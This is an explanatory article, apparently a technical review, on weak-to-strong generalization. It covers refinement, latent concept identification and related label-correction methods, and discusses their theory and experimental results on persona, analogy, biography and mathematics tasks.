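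The teacher's own concept is the most obvious one for its errors to resemble. OpenAI's researchers use the term *imitation saliency* for the worry that future models will copy human errors in this way. In the example, suppose that the strong model has a third concept at (0.6, 0, 0.8), the same position as the teacher, with a starting weight of 0.001. Each weak label adds 0.8/6, or about 0.13, to the log-odds of this concept over the target. The two have equal weight after about 47 examples, and after 100 the odds are more than 1,000 to 1 in favour of imitating the teacher. A moderate number of examples would therefore help, but a large number would undo the benefit.

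The strong model's inference is correct in Bayesian terms because the labels did come from the teacher, and a learner that can represent the teacher will infer this given enough labels. Halving each weak label's influence would only double the number of labels required. Limiting the total influence of all the labels would prevent this inference. A prompt of fixed length in effect sets such a limit, but it also leaves some weight on the other wrong concepts.

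### The error that a fixed prompt leaves

Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) studied this leftover weight in the follow-up paper, *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*. They asked whether any method could do better than refinement under the assumptions that theorists use to justify it. Their model is more general than the linear one. The source and the target are still mixtures of the same concepts in different proportions, but the target can now include several concepts. For instance, developers might want a model to explain science questions with analogies and answer everything else plainly.

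They look for a method whose error goes to zero as the data grow, on tasks where neither the strong model's answers nor the weak labels would be enough alone. Weak-label training fails this test, much as it did in the linear model. Refinement fails it too, for a reason that Proposition 3.2 of the follow-up makes explicit. In the refined labels, the proportion of concept k is

Σ (target's proportion of k′) × (probability that the strong model infers k when the teacher followed k′)

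where the sum runs over every concept k′. The strong model answers correctly under each concept, but it sometimes infers the wrong one. Suppose that it infers the right one of two concepts nine times in ten. If the developers want only concept A, 10% of the refined labels will follow concept B. If they want A for 80% of answers and B for 20%, A's share in the refined labels will be 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%. Relabelling more questions would only reproduce these proportions more exactly.

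This is consistent with Theorem 4.3 because the two results let different quantities grow. In the theorem, the error from wrong concepts disappears as m, the number of examples in the prompt, increases. The follow-up holds the prompt's length fixed, so a wrong concept keeps some weight unless the examples would be impossible under it. Likewise, if m is fixed in Theorem 4.3, relabelling more questions removes the estimation error from the bound but leaves the sum over wrong concepts unchanged. When the target is a single concept, a longer prompt would therefore reduce the error that the follow-up calls irreducible.

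A longer prompt may not help when the target includes several concepts. Suppose 80% of the teacher's examples follow concept A and 20% follow B. A strong model that assumes the whole prompt follows a single concept will become increasingly certain of A as examples accumulate, and B will disappear from its answers.

Somerstep and colleagues also analyse a variant of refinement that corrects one weak label at a time. This variant leaves little bias on questions where the concepts lead to very different weak answers, but more where the answers are similar.

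### Latent concept identification

The follow-up proposes another procedure, based on maximum likelihood, to show that the remaining error is avoidable in principle. Maximum likelihood chooses the parameter values that make the observed data most probable.

1. Fit a mixture model to the source data to estimate each of the strong model's concepts. If the weak model's answers from before its alignment are available, estimate its version of each concept as well.
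2. Fit a mixture model to the weak labels from the target, to estimate the aligned teacher's version of each concept and the target's proportions.
3. Match each concept in the target data to the closest one in the source data.
4. Combine the target's proportions with the strong model's version of each concept.

In the example, fitting the strong model's answers would reveal concepts at (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and fitting the weak labels would reveal one at (0.6, 0, 0.8). The squared distance from this weak concept is 0.8 to the target, (1, 0, 0), and 2 to the other concept, so the procedure matches it to the target. The procedure then gives all the weight to the target, and with enough data the error goes to zero. As long as the matching is right, the teacher's errors don't affect the final estimate.

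If the procedure could compare the teacher at (0.6, 0.8, 0) only with the strong model's concepts, matching would fail, because this teacher is closer to the wrong concept. The weak model's answers from before alignment could solve this problem. If the model made the same errors then whenever it followed the wanted concept, its earlier version of that concept would also lie near (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the match would be correct. This is an advantage over refinement, but Somerstep and colleagues mostly consider cases where no such answers exist, and they suggest matching against the strong model's concepts instead.

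The procedure works only if the data uniquely determine the concepts and their proportions. This holds if no concept's distribution of answers equals a weighted sum of the others. In the linear case, it is enough for the concept vectors to be linearly independent, which is easier to satisfy than the earlier requirement that they be at right angles. The condition is much more demanding for text from hidden Markov models, where each hidden state needs a word, or part of a word, that no other state can produce. Matching also requires the aligned teacher's version of each concept to be closer to the corresponding source version than to any other, by a margin larger than the estimation error.

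If the squared error of the fitted parameters falls like n^(−α), ignoring logarithmic factors, the error of the final estimate falls like n^(−α/2), where n is the size of the smaller data set. Extra answers from the strong model therefore can't make up for a shortage of weak labels.

For linear regressions like those in the example, the follow-up gives α = 1/4, citing *Convergence Rates for Gaussian Mixtures of Experts* (Ho, Yang and Jordan, 2019). This appears too pessimistic. Ho and colleagues prove that the error, not its square, falls like n^(−1/4), which corresponds to α = 1/2. Their result covers the realistic case in which the statistician doesn't know how many concepts there are and fits too many. With α = 1/2, halving the final error would take 16 times as much data, compared with 256 times for α = 1/4 and four times for an ordinary regression.

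The follow-up describes the procedure as idealized and possibly impractical for real tasks such as mathematical reasoning. Maximum likelihood needs a formula for the probability of every answer under every concept, and nobody has one for a language model. In mathematics, even identifying the separate concepts is hard. Refinement avoids these problems by leaving the inference to the strong model, so any mistakes in that inference end up in the refined labels.

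## Experiments with refined labels

If the theory is right, training a strong model on weak labels should lower its accuracy, while refining the labels first should teach it the desired style or skill without that loss. Somerstep and colleagues tested this with small open models as teachers (Falcon-7B, Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and a Gemma model with about two billion parameters). The students were GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini, both now several generations old.

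The students had to learn to adopt the pirate persona, solve mathematical word problems, and explain science through analogies. In the persona and analogy tasks, only the teachers received a prompt that named the style.

### The pirate persona

The training set was 100 questions from Dolly, a public collection of instructions. Each refinement prompt contained five weak answers as examples. The researchers tested the students on 100-question versions of the benchmarks TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, and AlpacaEval, a set of general requests. GPT-4o scored each answer ten times for content and for style, on a scale from 1 to 10, and the researchers averaged the scores.

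Training on weak labels pushed content scores well below the untrained model's, and the drop was larger when the teacher's answers were worse. With refined labels, content scores stayed close to or slightly above the untrained model's. Results on the analogy task were similar.

With GPT-4o-mini as the student, the researchers also compared refinement with two of OpenAI's remedies. For bootstrapping, they trained GPT-3.5-Turbo on the weak answers and then used it to teach GPT-4o-mini. The other remedy was a stand-in for the confidence loss. The scores on TruthfulQA were:

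| Method | Content (Llama 2 as teacher) | Style (Llama 2 as teacher) | Content (average of four teachers) | Style (average of four teachers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refinement | 7.33 | 7.99 | 7.26 | 7.31 |
| Bootstrapping | 3.79 | 8.42 | 3.77 | 7.31 |
| Stand-in for confidence loss | 7.92 | 2.38 | 6.92 | 3.79 |

On average, refinement transferred as much style as bootstrapping and kept far more of the content. On AlpacaEval, however, it kept more content but transferred less style. Its average content score was 8.2, against 5.2 for bootstrapping, and its style score was 5.7, against 7.0.

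Somerstep and colleagues needed a stand-in for OpenAI's confidence loss because OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't let customers change the training objective. They included every training question twice, once with the teacher's answer and once with the strong model's own. Half of the training data therefore taught the student to answer in its usual plain voice, so a low style score was almost inevitable. They expected this, and compare the method to a stronger pull toward the source in Proposition 3.2. OpenAI's loss instead uses the student's current predictions, which change during training. The comparison is therefore a fair test of mixing the two kinds of answer, but it provides little evidence about the confidence loss itself.

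With only 100 test questions, a difference like the one between 7.33 and 7.92 could easily be chance, unlike the one between 7.33 and 3.79. The content score is harder to interpret, because the instructions to GPT-4o listed helpfulness, depth, creativity and level of detail alongside accuracy. A student that had learned from its teacher to give one-line answers would lose points even when it was right. Weak-label training may therefore have lowered scores partly by making answers shorter, although the porcupine answer shows that students also learned false statements.

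A more serious limitation is that weak labels aren't needed to make a chat model talk like a pirate. The short prompt given to the teachers would presumably have worked on GPT-4o-mini too. The task is a useful demonstration because style and accuracy are easy to score separately, but it doesn't show that refinement can convey something the developers couldn't put into words.

The experiment fixed the number of examples in the prompt at five, so it also doesn't test the theorem's main quantitative prediction. If leftover weight on the plain concept holds the style score down, prompts with more examples should raise the score.

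### Having the model name the style

A second refinement method, infer-and-respond, aims to transfer more of the style. It has two steps:

1. Show the strong model a batch of weakly labelled questions and ask it to describe the common style in one sentence.
2. Put that sentence in the instructions and have the strong model answer each question again.

One question in the analogy task was about the principle of least action in physics. Llama-2-7B compared a physical system to a river that flows downhill to minimise its total energy, which misstates the principle. From answers like this, the strong model inferred a "friendly and engaging" style that used relatable examples and metaphors. Its own answer compared nature to someone choosing the quickest route across a crowded city, and explained that one can calculate the action for every possible path. This answer was better, although it also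 loosely equated action with energy and effort.

Training on these labels raised the style scores without lowering content, in both the persona and the analogy tasks. This makes sense because a model is less likely to revert to its usual voice when given an explicit instruction than when given five examples. The description also filters out the teacher's factual errors, because it covers only style. For the persona, however, the strong model is essentially inferring the prompt that the researchers gave the teachers. The method should work best when the desired concept is easy to describe, but developers could then also most easily write the instruction themselves.

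### Correcting one answer at a time

Inferring the concept can backfire if the weak labels suggest something harmful. Somerstep and colleagues had this problem when trying to teach models to write more often about women in male-dominated jobs. They generated short biographies of famous women in 52 such jobs, then had a language model add factual errors while keeping the names. One corrupted biography described the astronomer Vera Rubin as a botanist who had won the Nobel Prize in Literature. When the researchers asked the strong model to infer the values behind these texts, it inferred toxic values from the false accounts of women's achievements.

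Their alternative, ask-to-improve, skips the inference. It gives the strong model one question at a time with its weak answer and asks for a better one, and the improved answers become the training data. GPT-4o graded the accuracy of new biographies of the same 52 women from 0 to 10. The researchers measured representation by asking for stories about a person in each job and counting how many were about women.

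| Student | Training | Accuracy | Share of stories about women |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | none | 8.97 | 71% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | corrupted biographies | 7.80 | 100% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | improved biographies | 9.03 | 96% |
| GPT-4o-mini | none | 8.76 | 92% |
| GPT-4o-mini | corrupted biographies | 6.81 | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | improved biographies | 8.77 | 98% |

Ask-to-improve achieved nearly all of the shift toward women without reducing accuracy. GPT-4o-mini had little room to shift, since 92% of its stories were already about women. The accuracy test is also narrow because it covers only women who appeared in the training data. In addition, the errors were introduced deliberately and were not a weak model's real mistakes.

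Unlike the other two methods, this one shows the strong model the teacher's answer to the question it is relabelling, so the strong model may keep some of the answer's errors. For example, Judith Love Cohen was an aerospace engineer who worked on a guidance system that helped bring the Apollo 13 crew home. The corrupted biography described her as a marine biologist whose evacuation system saved the crew of a stranded ship, *Arctic Explorer 13*. The improved version corrected her profession but still included the ship.

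### Mathematics

Mathematics is a harder test than the persona experiment because the answers are right or wrong and the aim is to improve the strong model. Somerstep and colleagues used two standard datasets, GSM8K (school-level word problems) and MATH (competition problems). To keep the refinement prompts short, they included only three examples for GSM8K and two for MATH. GPT-4o gave a point only if both the final answer and the reasoning matched the answer key, which is strict for problems with more than one valid solution.

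Training on weak labels did not improve GPT-3.5-Turbo on either dataset with any of the three teachers, and often made it much worse. Training on refined labels did improve it. For GPT-4o-mini, refined labels again worked better than weak labels, but the model improved little over its untrained version. Somerstep and colleagues suggest that stronger models may need more sophisticated refinement. Another possible reason is that GPT-4o-mini already solved these problems about as well as it could, so examples in a prompt could not bring out any more ability.

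The weak labels came from *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (Yang, Ma and Liu, 2024), a separate project with a similar method. Its student was the raw pretrained version of Llama-2-70B, an open model. In one example, John has five more than twice as many roommates as Bob, who has ten. The weak model overlooked "twice" and answered 15 instead of 25.

Yang and colleagues put four random weak solutions in the strong model's prompt and had it solve the training questions itself. Fine-tuning on all of these solutions is essentially the refinement procedure of Algorithm 1. They also tried keeping only the questions on which the strong model's answer agreed with the teacher's. Accuracy on GSM8K, in per cent, was:

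| Teacher | Teacher's own accuracy | Student after weak-label training | Student after refinement | Student after refinement, agreeing answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 25.2 | 29.0 | 58.6 | 59.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 33.8 | 42.4 | 59.1 | 61.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.5 | 61.3 | 62.3 | 65.4 |

These figures are probably the best evidence for the theory's central claim. After weak-label training, the student's accuracy follows the teacher's, from 29% with the worst teacher to 61% with the best. After refinement, it stays between 58% and 63% whichever teacher provided the examples, which is what we would expect if the teacher's examples only identify the task and the skill comes from the strong model. Refinement therefore gains little when the teacher is nearly as good as the refined student, as Mistral was.

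Most of the improvement came from the prompt rather than the training that followed. With Gemma's solutions as examples, Llama-2-70B scored 56.5% before any fine-tuning. The choice of examples mattered more, and a carefully selected set of four raised the score to 64.1%. The calculations for Theorem 4.3 suggest this sensitivity to unlucky sets of examples. Yang and colleagues leave open how to pick good examples without knowing the right answers.

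Training on correct solutions would have brought the student to about 72%, so refinement left a gap of 10 to 13 points. When Yang and colleagues used the answer key to discard every refined solution with a wrong final answer, the student gained only 4 to 5 points. Wrong answers therefore seem to account for less than half of the gap, although discarding them also left the student with less training data. A second stage of training closed more of the gap. When at least six of ten sampled solutions agreed on an answer, Yang and colleagues treated it as correct and trained the student to prefer it to wrong alternatives, including the teacher's mistakes. With Gemma as teacher, this raised a version of the student from 56.0% to 64.5%.

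Whether weak-label training passes the stricter test here depends on the prompt used to measure the untrained model. Given only the question, Llama-2-70B scored 12% on GSM8K, or 18% when asked to think step by step, so training on even Gemma's labels improved it. But before training it reached 56.5% with the same teacher's examples in its prompt, and weak-label training left it far below that. GPT-3.5-Turbo is a chat assistant that could already solve such problems without examples, which largely explains why the same kind of training made it worse.

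On the harder MATH problems, the student trained on Gemma's labels scored 10.0%, below Gemma's own 11.6%. The full two-stage method raised the student's score to 16.0%. Yang and colleagues also tried the newer Llama-3-70B as the student. On GSM8K and MATH, prompting alone brought out most of its ability, and further training made little difference or hurt performance, much as with GPT-4o-mini.

The last experiment, on the olympiad-level problems of OlympicArena, is the clearest case of refinement failing. The teacher, the chat model Llama-3-8B-Instruct, scored 11.8%, and Llama-3-70B reached 12.5% after training on the teacher's labels. With weak examples in its prompt, however, Llama-3-70B scored only 8.6%, and training on its own solutions, filtered for agreement with the teacher's, brought it to just 9.6%. The second stage eventually raised the student to 15.7%. The test had only 313 questions,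 so these differences amount to a dozen or two correct answers, but they are in the direction the theory would predict, since the labels of a raw model that solves fewer problems than its teacher are of little use.

In both projects' GSM8K and MATH experiments, the teachers had first trained on thousands of correct solutions, much as OpenAI's teachers had trained on correct answers. A developer with that many correct solutions would probably train the strong model on them directly. The OlympicArena teacher had no such training, so that experiment is more realistic, but its results are also less encouraging.

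### The 2025 tests

In the follow-up paper, Somerstep and colleagues repeated the GSM8K experiment with GPT-3.5-Turbo and added an "oracle" comparison, in which the student trained on answers from GPT-4o. Refinement beat weak-label training but fell well short of the oracle. They interpreted this gap as a sign of the error that remains after refinement. The evidence for that interpretation is weak, because GPT-4o was much better at math than GPT-3.5-Turbo, and training on its answers may have given the student new abilities. The theory's target is the strong model's own best performance, which is a lower standard than the oracle.

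The follow-up's persona test is closer to the theory. With GPT-4o-mini as the student, it compared weak-label training and refinement with a simple version of latent concept identification. For the last method, the researchers clustered the strong model's answers by text similarity instead of fitting a mixture model, found the cluster that most resembled the weak labels, and fine-tuned the model on the answers in that cluster. Weak-label training lowered the content scores. Refinement preserved them but only partly transferred the persona. Clustering preserved them and transferred the persona fully.

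The test favoured clustering, though. Clustering can find a pirate cluster only if the strong model's answers already include plenty of pirate talk. The test treats those answers as a mixture of the two personas, whereas an ordinary assistant almost never talks like a pirate unprompted. The two styles are also so different that any reasonable method could tell them apart.

### Related methods and newer models

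No other group appears to have repeated the 2024 refinement experiments on models released in 2025 or 2026. Several have tested related ideas.

The closest is a method from *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025). The strong model first trains on the weak supervisor's answers, then writes an alternative to each one. The supervisor compares each pair, and the alternative replaces the original if the supervisor prefers it. The model then trains again on the updated set. In tests on mathematics, database code and safe instruction-following, with students as large as Llama-3-70B, this worked better than direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO is a common substitute for RLHF that uses the same comparisons to adjust the model directly.

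Ye and colleagues trace DPO's failure to the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point. When comparisons were unreliable, a weak penalty let the model learn the supervisor's mistakes, while a strong one kept it close to a starting model that had already learned mistakes from the weak answers. Rewriting the training data avoids this dilemma. The method also worked when people under time limits supplied both the answers and the comparisons, and this result is the most direct evidence on human supervision. Unlike Algorithm 1, the method requires supervisors to recognise a better answer.

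*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* replaces only some of the labels. A classifier estimates whether the strong model can answer each question correctly. If so, the strong model's answer becomes the label. If not, the method averages the weak label with the labels of similar questions. With GPT-2 as teacher and Qwen-14B as student, accuracy on science questions rose from 77.9% under plain weak-label training to 83.3%, against a ceiling of 93.4%. On two reading-comprehension datasets, the gain was about three points. Training the classifier requires correct answers from other datasets.

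The most recent results give less support to the case against training on weak labels. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) discards the teacher's labels that look unreliable and leaves the rest unchanged. A small network, trained on a different dataset with known answers, judges each label from the teacher's internal activity. The students came from the Qwen3 and OLMo 2 families, and the comparison includes the untrained models. On multiple-choice questions, Qwen3-14B scored 79.4% untrained and 86.0% after plain training on labels from Qwen3-0.6B, a teacher that was right only 52.6% of the time. Filtering the labels raised the score to 87.1%, essentially the same as the 87.0% from training on correct labels. Plain weak-label training beat the untrained model on these questions in all eight pairings of teacher and student.

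It also worked in mathematics, the task on which GPT-3.5-Turbo had got worse. Qwen3-4B rose from 10.9% to 19.6% with a teacher that solved 4% of the test problems. Two differences from the 2024 experiments probably matter. First, the students were raw pretrained models, which have more to gain from any training on the task. Second, Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained them in mathematics by reinforcement learning, in which a student learns from its own attempts at a solution rather than copying the teacher's reasoning line by line. As in refinement, the student learns from text it wrote itself.

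In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) found that training on weak labels often leaves the student worse than its teachers when the data differ from what the teachers know. Their method combines several weak teachers and learns during training how much weight to give each. It outperformed the alternatives by more than 30% on unfamiliar data and gave more weight to the more accurate teachers.
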